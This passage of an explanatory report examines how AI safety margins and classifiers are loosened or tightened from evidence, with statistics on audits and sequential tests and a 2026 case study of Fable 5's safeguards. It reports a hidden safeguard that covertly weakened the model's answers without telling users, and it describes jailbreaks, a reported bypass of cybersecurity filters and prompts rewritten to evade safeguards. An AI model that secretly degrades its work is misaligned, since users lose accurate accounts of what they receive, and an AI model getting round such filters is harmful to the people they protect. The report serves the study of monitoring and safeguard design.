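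(2√(ln N) + 1) / T^(1/3)

where N is the number of margins on the list. The share of audits and the shortfall therefore shrink at the same rate. With 32 margins:

| Rounds | Share audited | Number of audits | Largest expected shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 5% | 400 | 24 percentage points |
| 1 million | 1% | 10,000 | 4.7 percentage points |
| 1 billion | 0.1% | 1 million | 0.5 percentage points |

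These figures are too loose for a 1% target unless the system runs for a very long time. Every audited round also counts as a miss in them, because the system made no prediction in that round. In a run of a million rounds, the audits alone would reach the 1% limit. Choosing cleverly which rounds to audit can't improve the worst case, though it may help when the data follow a pattern.

Skalse and colleagues tested the method on prompts to language models. A small classifier, trained only on plainly worded prompts, labeled each prompt as safe or as belonging to one of 13 categories of risk. Its accuracy was 79% on new plainly worded prompts but 59% on prompts rewritten to evade safeguards. The method audited about 5% of the prompts in each group.

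On the rewritten prompts, with β at 0.75 and 8 margins on the list, coverage was 78% and the average set contained 5.75 of the 14 categories. With 64 margins, coverage was 72% and the average set contained 2.99. The theoretical bound held throughout. Adaptive conformal inference, which received the right answer after every prompt, achieved the same coverage with somewhat smaller sets, but the difference was modest given that it had about twenty times as many labels.

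This is good evidence that a few random checks can replace most of the feedback, but not that the resulting filter would be safe. At 72% coverage, more than a quarter of the prompts were either audited or had their true category left out of the set. The proof also assumes that the sequence of prompts is fixed in advance, so it covers an attacker who knows the classifier and the method, but not one who watches which prompts get through and uses that to write the next one.

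## How much clean evidence should loosening require?

A clean record limits how common violations can be, though it can't show that they never happen. If each trial independently has the same chance p of a violation, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper limit on the violation rate of about 3/n.

| Clean trials | 95% upper limit on the violation rate | Time at one trial per second |
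|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 5 minutes |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 50 minutes |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 35 days |

One violation raises the limit to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to about 6.3/n. Showing that the rate is below 1% then takes about 475 or 630 trials, respectively, instead of 300.

The basic rule loosens the margin at a fixed speed without first requiring this evidence. With a step size of 0.2 metres, 300 clean steps lower the delivery robot's margin by 0.6 metres. An *evidence gate* instead keeps the margin unchanged until the record supports a smaller one.

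### What does the record cover?

The 3/n limit applies only to the margin and conditions used in the trials. For example, 300 clean steps on an empty pavement don't show how safely a robot would move through a crowd.

The trials also have to be independent, and steps one second apart usually aren't. If the robot takes ten seconds to pass someone, those ten steps are closer to one trial than to ten. Counting encounters instead of steps is safer, but 300 encounters take five hours at one a minute.

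Undetected violations weaken the limit further. If sensors detect a share q of violations, n steps without a recorded violation support an upper limit of about 3/(qn) on the true rate. If sensors detect 25% of violations, the robot needs 1,200 such steps to support a 1% limit.

Even a perfect record at one margin doesn't show that a smaller margin is safe. In the crowd outside the school, the risk was 10% at 1 metre and 1% at 1.5 metres, so each 10-centimetre reduction multiplied the risk by about 1.6. To show that the risk will stay below 1% after another such reduction, the robot must show that its present risk is below 0.63%, which takes about 475 clean steps. A designer who doesn't know how quickly the risk rises can't do this calculation. In that case, small reductions limit how wrong each move can be, but the record doesn't justify them in advance.

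### Why repeated checks are a problem

The 5% chance of error applies only to a single attempt. A robot that waits for 300 clean steps in a row gets a new attempt after every violation, so it will eventually succeed whatever its risk. If the true violation rate is exactly 1%, success takes 32 minutes on average. If the rate is 2%, twice the target, success takes about six hours.

An *always-valid* test avoids this problem by limiting the chance of ever reaching a wrong conclusion, no matter how often the operator looks. For example, the robot can keep a score that starts at 1, multiply it by 0.999/0.99 (about 1.009) after each clean step, and divide it by 10 after each violation. The robot may loosen its margin when the score reaches 20.

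If the violation rate is 1%, the score stays the same on average, because 0.99 × 1.00909 + 0.01 × 0.1 = 1. Like a gambler's money in a fair game, a score that starts at 1 then has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. At higher violation rates, the chance is smaller. Without violations, the robot passes after 332 steps, only slightly more than the single-attempt test requires, and each violation adds about 254 steps.

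However, a safe robot may also fail. The score above suits a robot with a violation rate near 0.1%. A robot with a rate of 0.5%, half the target, has only about a 51% chance of ever passing. Changing the multipliers to 0.995/0.99 and 0.5 would let it pass after about 32 minutes on average, but even a flawless robot would then need 595 clean steps.

### Monitoring a model in use

This score is a form of the *sequential probability ratio test*, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed. It requires a known probability model, which is easy for yes-or-no violations but not for more complicated measures of error. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, give an always-valid test that only requires independent observations and errors of limited size. It works as follows:

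1. Before deployment, it calculates an upper limit on the model's error rate from labelled test cases.
2. During use, it updates a lower limit on the average error rate since deployment. This limit is designed to hold at every moment at once.
3. It raises an alarm when the lower limit exceeds the upper limit by more than a chosen tolerance.

If a filter makes errors on 10% of 1,000 test cases, a standard formula gives an upper limit of 14.3% on its true error rate, with a 2.5% chance that this limit is wrong. With a tolerance of 5 percentage points, the alarm sounds once the lower limit on the error rate in use passes 19.3%. With 10,000 test cases and the same 10% error rate, the threshold would be 16.4%. If the lower limit also has a 2.5% chance of ever being wrong, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%.

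The alarm goes off only when the test can establish harm, so the absence of an alarm may just mean that few outcomes are known. A system that loosens whenever there is no alarm treats missing evidence as evidence of safety. An evidence gate has to reverse the test and allow loosening only when an always-valid upper limit on violations falls below the target.

Averaging since deployment also makes the test slow to detect a late change. If the filter has a 10% error rate over its first 10,000 cases and a 30% rate afterwards, the average takes another 3,333 cases to pass 15%, and the test needs still more to allow for statistical uncertainty. Podkopaev and Ramdas suggest starting a separate test at every step and raising an alarm when any of them does. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) applies another method to the same problem and reports that the expected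 detection delay is shorter when the change does more harm.

Both tests need true outcomes, which are often expensive. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) combine a few true outcomes with many predicted ones in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*. Suppose an automatic judge labels 3% of 5,000 answers harmful. People check another 200 answers and find 4% harmful, while the judge labels 2.5% of the same 200 harmful. The judge's rate is 1.5 percentage points too low on these answers, so adding 1.5 points to the original 3% gives a corrected estimate of 4.5%.

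This correction works on average however poor the judge is. A good judge makes the estimate less variable, which lets the monitor raise an alarm sooner with the same limit on false alarms. Zhang and colleagues tested their method on images, language models and telecommunications, and report that it made monitoring faster and more accurate than earlier methods did. The method still needs some true outcomes in every round, so it reduces the number of audits but does not eliminate them.

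### Starting from prior confidence

The 3/n limit leaves out what engineers knew before the trials, which makes it very demanding for cars. American drivers had about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles in 2013. Driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that their rate is no higher.

Bayesian inference can include earlier evidence, such as checks of an emergency braking system. It normally requires a *prior*, a full probability distribution over the possible failure rates. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) warn in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that specifying one usually adds assumptions that nobody can justify. When few or no failures have been observed, the conclusion depends heavily on those assumptions.

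*Conservative Bayesian inference* asks for less. The assessor might say only, "I am 90% confident that the failure rate is below this goal." Many priors fit that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least confidence after the trials. With no failures, this worst case puts the 90% exactly at the goal and the other 10% just above the limit that the assessor wants to prove. For 95% final confidence, the required number of clean trials is about

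n = ln(19 × (1 − θ)/θ) / (p − g)

where θ is the prior confidence, g is the goal and p is the limit to prove.

*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) applies the method to cars designed to be 100 times safer than human drivers. The table gives the miles needed to show that these cars are at least as safe as human drivers.

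| Prior confidence that the cars meet their goal | Miles without a fatality |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |

The middle row comes from the formula, and the other two are published results. Strong prior evidence reduces the required testing by about three quarters, while weak prior evidence makes the method stricter than the 3/n limit. Even with unlimited testing, the method can't support a failure rate below the original goal, because the prior contains no information about lower rates.

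### Growing exposure in stages

Even 69 million miles is far too many to drive before any deployment. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) therefore ask only how likely a system is to get through its next stage without an accident, given its clean record so far. If that probability is high enough, the operator runs the next stage, and the longer clean record then supports a larger stage. They call this *confidence bootstrapping*.

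The simplest version starts with the probability that the system has no dangerous fault. For the rest of the prior, it again assumes the worst case, here a fault rare enough to have escaped notice so far but common enough to appear in the next stage. The table shows how much prior confidence the method requires.

| Length of next stage, relative to the record so far | For a 90% chance of no accident | For 95% | For 99% |
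|---|---|---|---|
| One fifth | 26% | 50% | 86% |
| Equal | 67% | 82% | 96% |
| 3 times | 80% | 90% | 98% |
| 10 times | 86% | 93% | 99% |

In one of the paper's examples, the operator is 80% confident that a car has at most one accident per 100 million kilometres. Each test car drives 10,000 kilometres a month, so an accident rate that low adds so little risk during early testing that the method can treat it as zero. If the operator wants at least a 90% chance of no accident in each new stage, the next stage can be three times as long as the accident-free distance driven so far.

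One car drives for a month. If it has no accident, three cars can drive for the second month, and if they have none either, nine can drive for the third. If that month is also clean, the fleet has a record of 13 accident-free vehicle-months, which supports another 39, so the nine cars can continue for 4.3 months. The required 90% does not apply to the first month, because there is no record yet and the prior alone guarantees only about 80%. People near the first car bear the risk that the prior is too optimistic.

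Fast growth uses up this allowance sooner. In another example, five vehicles operate for two years, and then a factory starts adding ten a month. At that point, the record supports only 10 more months at the required 95% confidence. If the factory instead adds three a month for the first year and ten a month after that, the supported period never falls below 15.4 months.

One accident removes all the confidence this version provides, because the accident shows the system had a fault. Bishop and colleagues consider that reasonable in early operation, when a sufficiently safe car should have no accidents. They acknowledge that the method becomes inadequate later, because even an acceptably safe fleet will eventually have an accident. The method also assumes that neither the system nor its use changes, although developers update driverless cars often.

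For the same reason, confidence bootstrapping doesn't directly justify a smaller safety margin. It lets an operator put more copies of the same robot on similar streets. A robot that passes closer to people is operating differently, so its old record no longer applies.

### When conditions change

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives an old record partial weight after a change, based on how confident the assessor is that the new conditions are no worse. Discarding the record after every change would waste evidence, but counting all of it could be dangerous.

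Their example is a driverless car that moves from winter to summer in the same city. About 14% of winter situations and 9% of summer situations are difficult, and the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter. After 200 clean summer trials, the assessor can be 84.4% confident that the car fails in at most 1 in 1,000 situations. Adding 1,000 clean winter trials raises this to about 89.9%, the same gain as from only about 120 more summer trials. Further winter trials add less and less.

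Loosening usually moves in the opposite direction, from safer conditions to riskier ones. An assessor has no reason to believe that a 1-metre margin is "no worse" than a 1.5-metre one, so they cannot use this argument to credit the earlier record when the margin shrinks.

### When records leave things out

Records may also omit the type of failure. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, study a safety monitor that can either raise a false alarm or miss a danger. Omitting the type makes no difference while the record is clean. After one failure, however, regaining the earlier level of confidence can take about 1,000 times as many clean trials when the record gives the type as when it doesn't.

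An assessor who doesn't know which type of failure occurred can therefore be far too optimistic while trying to be careful. A good monitor might almost never make one kind of error, so a single error of that kind would be strong evidence that the monitor isn't good, but a record that lists only "failure" leaves out this evidence. If the assessor can't set a minimum rate for each kind of error a good monitor makes, no number of clean trials restores confidence. Salako and Muhammad recommend calculating the result for every possible combination of failure types and using the lowest. Their analysis doesn't cover failures missing from the record.

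A long clean record can even reduce confidence if the trials may be related. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, show that confidence eventually falls when the assessor starts with too little of it. Salako and Muhammad find a similar effect. Clean trials raise confidence at first, but a very long clean run could also mean that the system is in a calm period, which is weak evidence about its overall failure rate. The delivery robot's night on an empty pavement is an extreme example of such a period.

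### A guardrail that waits for confirmations

*LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) applies an evidence gate to a guardrail, a model that allows or refuses an AI agent's actions. The guardrail itself never changes, but it can use rules learned from users' reports of its mistakes. At the end of each day, another language model turns the new reports into general rules, for example that professionals bound by confidentiality may still share public information.

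The system counts how many cases support each rule (s) and how many contradict it (c). If every accuracy from 0 to 1 was equally likely before counting, the rule's accuracy given these counts follows a *beta distribution*, Beta(1 + s, 1 + c). The guardrail uses a rule only if the 5% quantile of this distribution is at least 0.55. Under this model, there is then at least a 95% probability that the rule is right more than 55% of the time.

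Without contradictions, the 5% quantile is 0.05^(1/(s + 1)):

| Confirmations | 5% quantile | Passes 0.55? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.224 | no |
| 2 | 0.368 | no |
| 3 | 0.473 | no |
| 4 | 0.549 | no |
| 5 | 0.607 | yes |

A rule with one contradiction needs about seven confirmations. A threshold of 0.99 would require 298 confirmations and no contradictions, close to the 300 that the 3/n limit gives for a 1% error rate.

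The five confirmations may be weaker evidence than they seem. A new rule starts with one confirmation for each of that day's reports whose correct answer (allow or refuse) matches the rule's. If enough reports match, the guardrail can start using the rule before testing it on any new case.

#### Did the gate help?

Kim and colleagues tested the system on two sets of privacy decisions and one set of harmful requests to AI agents. They simulated deployment with 50 or 60 cases a day for 5 or 10 days. The table gives average F1 scores on separate test cases after the last day. F1 accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, and a perfect score is 1.

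| Method | Correct reports | 10% of reports reversed | 20% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrail without learning | 0.818 | 0.818 | 0.818 |
| Similar past cases (Synapse) | 0.891 | 0.878 | 0.863 |
| General rules without a gate (ReasoningBank) | 0.936 | 0.882 | 0.857 |
| LiSA | 0.962 | 0.933 | 0.917 |

LiSA also stores narrower rules for situations where similar cases have different answers, and these don't have to pass the gate. In a separate comparison, removing only the gate barely changed the score when reports were correct (0.962 to 0.959), but lowered it from 0.917 to 0.854 when 20% of reports were reversed. A gate based on the simple share of confirmations scored only 0.883, because it counts one confirmation out of one as perfect accuracy.

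This is good evidence that waiting for several confirmations protects against random mistakes in reports. It doesn't show how the gate would handle an organised group that submits the same false report many times. The simulation also reported every mistake the guardrail made, while real users miss many. And F1 doesn't separate harmful actions that the guardrail allowed from harmless ones it refused, so the results don't show whether the gate made loosening safer. Kim and colleagues allow a stricter threshold for rules that permit actions than for rules that refuse them, but they don't demonstrate its effect.

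### What does each policy cost?

Caution about loosening usually leaves the margin larger than the target requires. The figures below compare this excess for the crowd outside the school, where a margin of 1.5 metres gives the target rate of 1%. They assume that the robot adds 19.8 centimetres immediately after every violation, and they leave out the swings in the margin.

| Policy for loosening | Violation rate reached | Typical margin |
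|---|---|---|
| 2 mm after each clean step (the basic rule) | 1% | 1.5 m |
| The basic rule with a floor of 1 metre | 1% | 1.5 m |
| 1 mm after each clean step | 0.5% | 1.65 m |
| 10 cm after each 300 clean steps in a row | about 0.14% | about 1.9 m |

#### Slow loosening

Tightening immediately and loosening slowly is easy to build, but it also lowers the target rate. In this crowd, halving the loosening speed adds about 15 centimetres of distance, and the margin still falls during quiet periods.

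#### Floors

A *floor* is a minimum margin that applies whatever the record. A floor of 1 metre changes nothing in this crowd, because the robot needs more than that anyway. On a narrow pavement where 70 centimetres would be enough, the same floor adds 30 centimetres and may leave the robot without a path.

In return, a floor of 1 metre means that after a quiet night the robot needs 3 violations in a row to return to a margin of 1.5 metres, instead of the 8 it needed when the margin stopped at zero. A designer has to base the floor on something other than the clean record, such as braking distance, or the floor will have the same weakness as the margin.

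#### Evidence gates in steps

Loosening in steps gives the robot time to observe each new margin before it tries a smaller one. However, reducing the margin by half a metre this way takes at least 1,500 clean steps, or 25 minutes, compared with about 4 minutes under the basic rule.

The larger problem comes from combining the gate with immediate tightening. Each violation adds nearly 20 centimetres to the margin, and the robot needs two full runs of 300 clean steps to remove them. In the crowd, the margin therefore stays about 40 centimetres larger than necessary, and violations occur about one-seventh as often as the operator allowed. An operator who wants the original target has to tighten less after each violation or require shorter clean runs before loosening.

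The gate also counts steps when nobody is nearby, so 10,000 clean steps on an empty pavement would still lower the margin by 3.3 metres, compared with 20 metres under the basic rule. Counting only steps with somebody nearby prevents this, but the robot then takes longer to collect its 300 steps.

### Can a gate freeze the system?

A strict gate can keep a system cautious long after the reason for caution has gone. If a swinging shop sign causes false reports on 0.5% of steps, the margin still settles under the basic rule, at a true violation rate of 0.5%. With the gate, the robot rarely gets through 300 steps without a report, and every report adds 19.8 centimetres to the margin, which grows until the robot can no longer move.

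Rare harms cause the same problem even when every report is correct. To support a limit of one collision per million steps, the robot needs 3 million clean steps at each margin. Five reductions of 10 centimetres would take nearly six months of continuous driving, and the weather and the crowds would have changed by then. A fleet of 100 robots could collect the steps for each reduction in about eight hours, but a flaw they all share would put people near every robot at risk.

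*Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) describes this circular problem for driverless cars. Only large-scale deployment can remove the remaining uncertainty about their safety, but that uncertainty is also a reason not to deploy them. The paper proposes basing the decision on testing, sound engineering, feedback after deployment and a strong safety culture, instead of waiting for statistical proof.

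LiSA has a smaller version of the same circular problem. A rule below the threshold doesn't influence decisions, so it can't gain confirmations through use, only from new reports. This did little harm in the simulations, where the guardrail still improved far beyond its starting score of 0.818.

Counting near misses can shorten the robot's test. At the earlier ratio of one collision per 1,000 close passes, the operator can require evidence that close passes happen on fewer than 1 in 1,000 steps. That takes 3,000 steps without a close pass, or 50 minutes instead of 35 days. However, the ratio might differ at a smaller margin.

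## What has happened when AI safeguards were adjusted in use?

The best-documented case is Fable 5, an AI model whose safeguards Anthropic tightened and loosened several times in 2026 while it was in use. Anthropic's staff made the changes themselves, but they faced the same difficulty as an automatic rule would, because users complained when the filters blocked harmless requests, while harmful requests that got through left few traces.

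### A cautious launch

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 together with Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, which only a small group of vetted organisations could use. Fable 5's classifiers screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts at distillation, which means using one model's answers to train a competing model. When a classifier flags a request, a less capable model answers instead, which Anthropic calls a *fallback*, and the user sees a notice.

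Anthropic says in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that it tuned the classifiers cautiously so that it could release the model safely and quickly, and that more than 95% of sessions had no fallback. The remaining sessions include requests that the classifiers were right to stop, so their share is not the false-alarm rate.

The biology filter blocked almost everything related to biology. Anthropic later explained that Fable 5 could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon, which could be catastrophic. A very broad filter let people use the model for other work immediately, whereas waiting for a more precise one would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

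For cybersecurity, Anthropic sorts requests into four categories. It aims to block prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, and high-risk ones, such as breaking into a system to test its defences, and to allow harmless ones, such as debugging. In the low-risk category, which includes finding flaws that other models can already find, it allows many requests but still blocks a large fraction so that fewer high-risk ones get through. This wide safety margin also limits the damage from a *jailbreak*, a way of prompting a model to get around its safeguards. Anthropic says that someone who gets only slightly past the filter reaches requests that were probably harmless anyway.

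The safety margin soon caught harmless requests. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* describes asking "What is protein?" and getting a fallback, though the same question received a normal answer within days. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Andrej Karpathy, who had joined Anthropic the month before, praised the model but called its safeguards "a little too trigger-happy".

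Anthropic had also given Fable 5 a hidden safeguard, which weakened its answers without notice when the system detected requests about building cutting-edge AI models. The company expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic and defended it as a way to avoid helping those most willing to break its terms. Researchers objected within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the hidden limits "appalling". Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI argued that they would concentrate power, because Anthropic could still use its best model for the same research. Anthropic apologised, said it would make the safeguard visible, and warned that users might see more false alarms while it refined the classifiers. Making the safeguard visible also improves feedback, because users can't report a false alarm that looks like an ordinary poor answer.

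### Tightening after a reported bypass

On 12 June the US government imposed export controls on both models after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. The order barred foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone.

Anthropic argued that the bypass was minor. In its tests, several less capable models found the same software flaws, and the technique gave access only to routine defensive work that the classifiers block as a safety margin. By that account, the bypass was a near miss because it did not give access to the harmful work the margin is meant to prevent.

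The company tightened the safeguards anyway by training a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It accepted that this classifier would flag harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and users regained access the next day.

One report of a miss can therefore outweigh many complaints about false alarms. That report led to nearly three weeks without the model, followed by a stricter filter. But the bypass became known only because researchers looked for one and reported it, and someone who had found it first and wanted to use it would have kept it secret.

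### Loosening in August and September

The biology filter, by contrast, became less restrictive. *‘Access versus catastrophe’: Anthropic reopens biology on its top model* (Constantin, 2026) says users had reported that harmless requests set off the safeguards and that some sessions stopped mid-task. On 7 August Anthropic announced an update that had reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its tests.

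Anthropic says the change took several weeks of work. Staff rewrote the rules for what the classifier should block, describing harmless uses in detail, and asked internal and outside experts to comment. They then used the rules to produce new training data, retrained the classifier and checked that it still generally flagged harmful and dual-use research. Questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology now mostly get through. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model.

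Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* tells users of Claude Code, the company's programming tool, to expect about 60% fewer interventions per session from the cybersecurity safeguards. Part of the drop comes from a policy change that allows Fable 5.1 to look for flaws in software, but not to write programs that exploit them. Yet Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) also reports that the company chose a wider safety margin for cybersecurity because the new model is more capable. Fable 5.1's classifiers still fire more readily than those on Opus 5, a less capable model.

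One benchmark gives a rough idea of how much the safeguards reduce performance. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of programming tasks, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%, although they are the same model. When Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards intervened, the older Opus 4.8 completed the task instead.

Fable 5.2 came out on 9 November and kept strong safeguards in both fields. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) also mentions a recent expansion of the programmes through which vetted organisations can apply for Mythos. These programmes reduce the margin only for particular users. A request to design a protein may read the same whether it comes from a drug company or an attacker, so checking who is asking can justify a smaller margin when the text of the request can't.

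### Which figures did Anthropic publish?

The announcements give numbers for how often the safeguards intervened, but hardly any for how often they missed something.

| Change in 2026 | Interventions and false alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June, launch | Fallbacks in under 5% of sessions | None in one outside partner's test |
| 1 July, new cybersecurity classifier | More false alarms, no number | Over 99% of attempts with one known technique blocked |
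| 7 August, retrained biology classifier | About 85% fewer fallbacks | No number |
| 1 September, Fable 5.1 | About 60% fewer interventions per Claude Code session | No number, but no critical jailbreak found |

Neither of the two results on misses gives an overall miss rate. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 answered none of the harmful cybersecurity requests in the partner's test, even when the tester added any of 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. Without the number of requests, readers can't calculate an upper limit on the miss rate. The test also covered only single messages. In longer tasks, the UK's AI Security Institute had already made some progress towards a universal jailbreak, although an external bug bounty had found no such jailbreak in over 1,000 hours.

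The figure of over 99% covers one technique that Anthropic already knew about and had trained the classifier to stop. The text of the announcement for the August update doesn't include the share of harmful requests that got past the old classifier or the new one. Comparing those shares would show whether the change reduced safety.

Even the figures on false alarms are ambiguous. In August, the 85% figure referred to all biology-related fallbacks, but in September Anthropic applied it to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. The same post describes the 60% figure once as a drop in interventions and once as a drop in false positives. The difference is small if nearly all blocked requests were harmless, which may well be true, but the published numbers don't show that.

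### Moving the threshold or improving the filter

A typical filter gives each request a score for how dangerous it looks and blocks requests that score above a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lets more harmful requests through. A more accurate filter can reduce false alarms without letting more harmful requests through.

Suppose harmless requests score 0 on average and harmful ones score 3, and both vary around their averages with a standard deviation of 1.

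| Filter | Harmless requests blocked | Harmful requests missed |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold at 1 | 15.9% | 2.3% |
| Threshold raised to 2 | 2.3% | 15.9% |
| Threshold raised to 2 after retraining lifts harmful requests to an average of 4 | 2.3% | 2.3% |

Raising the threshold cuts false alarms by 86%, about the same as the drop in biology fallbacks, but it also lets through seven times as many harmful requests. Retraining the filter achieves the same cut without letting through more harmful requests. Users who send harmless requests can't tell these two changes apart. To distinguish them, the operator has to run the old and new filters on the same set of known harmful requests.

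The August update probably combined both. The company retrained its classifier, and its diagram of the change shows the boundary moving to let more requests through. Constantin's article also describes the update as a loosening, but calls it "a rewrite, not a removal". Much of the 85% could be a real improvement in accuracy, because the launch filter blocked even questions clearly unrelated to weapons research. But a filter that blocks nearly all biology also misses very few dangerous biology requests, so its replacement could hardly miss fewer and might miss more.

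A developer can also reduce interventions by changing what the filter is meant to stop. In July, Anthropic aimed to block searches for software flaws that other widely available models couldn't find. From September, Fable 5.1 could search source code for flaws at every level of access. A blocked search that used to count as a correct intervention now counts as a false alarm, even if the classifier gives it the same score.

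Whether such a change is safe depends on what people do with the newly allowed answers. Anthropic makes the general argument that defenders gain more than attackers when researchers find and responsibly disclose flaws. Anthropic doesn't say how much of the 60% drop came from the new policy and how much from better classification.

The September system card shows why the number of false alarms is a poor measure of caution. The company widened its margin and still expected fewer false alarms than at Fable 5's launch. This could happen if the classifier improved or the list of blocked uses got shorter.

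### Who reports the mistakes?

Suppose the filter in the last example handles a million requests a day, of which 100 are harmful. One in 1,000 people whose requests are wrongly blocked complains, and 1 in 100 harmful requests that the filter misses is eventually discovered.

| | Threshold at 1 | Threshold at 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests blocked per day | 159,000 | 23,000 |
| Complaints per day | 159 | 23 |
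| Harmful requests missed per day | 2.3 | 15.9 |
| Average time between reports of a miss | 44 days | 6 days |

When the operator raises the threshold, complaints drop on the first day. The first report of a miss takes about six days, even if every miss that gets reported is reported immediately, and a single report wouldn't show that anything had changed. Three reports take 19 days on average. They would be fairly strong evidence of a change, since the chance of that many in 19 days at the old threshold is only about 1%. In those 19 days, about 300 harmful requests get through, compared with 43 at the old threshold.

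Outsiders can also measure false alarms. The study *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* gave Fable 5 harmless multiple-choice exam questions and counted how many its classifier blocked. It warns that the company can retune the classifier at any time without changing the model, so the measured rates apply only to the time of the test.

Measuring misses is much harder because a tester needs realistic harmful requests and enough expertise to judge whether the answers would help an attacker. In June, Anthropic opened a programme for security researchers to report jailbreaks. Such testing can establish that a bypass exists, but not how often people use one.

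The company can therefore learn from complaints when to loosen a safeguard, but it learns little from them about when to tighten one. Requiring several reports before acting, as LiSA does, protects against mistaken complaints but can't make up for missing reports. This imbalance needn't lead to looser safeguards, because a company that fears catastrophe may keep a filter strict despite complaints, as Anthropic did with professional biology. But it does mean that a drop in complaints after an update is no evidence that the update was safe.

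The imbalance is smaller in some other fields. When a bank's fraud filter misses a stolen card, the cardholder often notices the charge and disputes it. When a hospital's warning system misses a patient who is getting worse, the patient's record may later show it. This evidence comes late and doesn't cover every miss, but the bank and the hospital can compare it with their systems' decisions. But the target of a cyberattack may never learn that an AI model helped the attacker, or which one.

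### Searching for the misses

Anthropic has since added a method that looks for misuse instead of waiting for reports. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) describe how the system follows each of the model's responses with a short instruction to assess the safety of the conversation. The assessment covers whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, whether the model refused and how urgently a person should review the case. This takes little extra computation, because the model has already processed the conversation and only has to write a few more words.

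On Fable 5, self-assessment flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. The 78% and 94% figures measure agreement with the stronger classifier, not the share of all harmful conversations detected, because the comparison leaves out any that the stronger classifier misses. Dividing the number of flagged conversations by 0.78 would still undercount harmful conversations if both methods miss the same cases.

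A 1% false-positive rate also produces many false alarms when misuse is rare. If 100 conversations in a million are harmful, self-assessment would flag about 78 of them and about 10,000 harmless ones. Fewer than 1 flag in 100 would be correct, so reviewers have to rely on the priority scores to decide where to start.

Most importantly, since June self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that the company's other methods had missed, which shows that records from those older methods made misuse look rarer than it was. This isn't evidence that the August or September changes let more misuse through, because self-assessment looks for every kind of harmful request.

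In another case, Anthropic's biological weapons filters did not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where contractors talk to its models and give feedback. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports that about 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging, so the company had no record at all.

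The logging was off, so the share of violations detected was zero and the lack of reports supported no upper limit on the violation rate. Anyone who treated it as a clean record of 133 million independent trials would have wrongly inferred a limit of about 1 violation in 44 million. An automatic rule based on this log would have loosened the filter throughout the eleven months.

Anthropic later had another model, Claude Sonnet 5, check everything people had written on those platforms during the period. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from the company's own teams and 378 from deliberate attempts to test the models, which left 62 others. This suggests that real misuse was rare, although the count includes only what Sonnet 5 recognised as harmful. The review was possible only because the raw transcripts still existed.

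A similar gap in Fable 5's business traffic would be harder to investigate. At launch, Anthropic required all such traffic to be kept for 30 days, partly to help find new attacks and false alarms. If a failure lasted eleven months, a reviewer could check only the last month. Eligible customers can use Fable 5.1 with no data retention until a new system that keeps the data in their own storage is ready. This protects their privacy but leaves no transcripts from that period for a later audit.

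### Should the threshold change at all?

An operator can keep complaints and silence from influencing the threshold by setting it once, on examples with known outcomes, and then leaving it alone. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, tested this for monitors that check a language model's output as it appears. The basic version works as follows:

1. The operator collects labelled conversations that resemble those the monitor will see in use.
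2. A separate model scores how safe each conversation looks after every step.
3. For each possible threshold, the operator counts the safe conversations whose score would have fallen below it at any point. These are the false alarms.
4. The operator picks the highest threshold for which (false alarms + 1) / (safe conversations + 1) is no more than the permitted rate.
5. In use, the monitor raises an alarm the first time a score falls below the threshold.

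With a limit of 5%, the chosen threshold may cause up to 49 false alarms on 999 safe conversations. This keeps the false alarm rate within 5% on average over all the samples the operator might have collected. A stricter version gives a chosen level of confidence that the particular threshold meets the limit. For 95% confidence, it would allow only about 35 false alarms.

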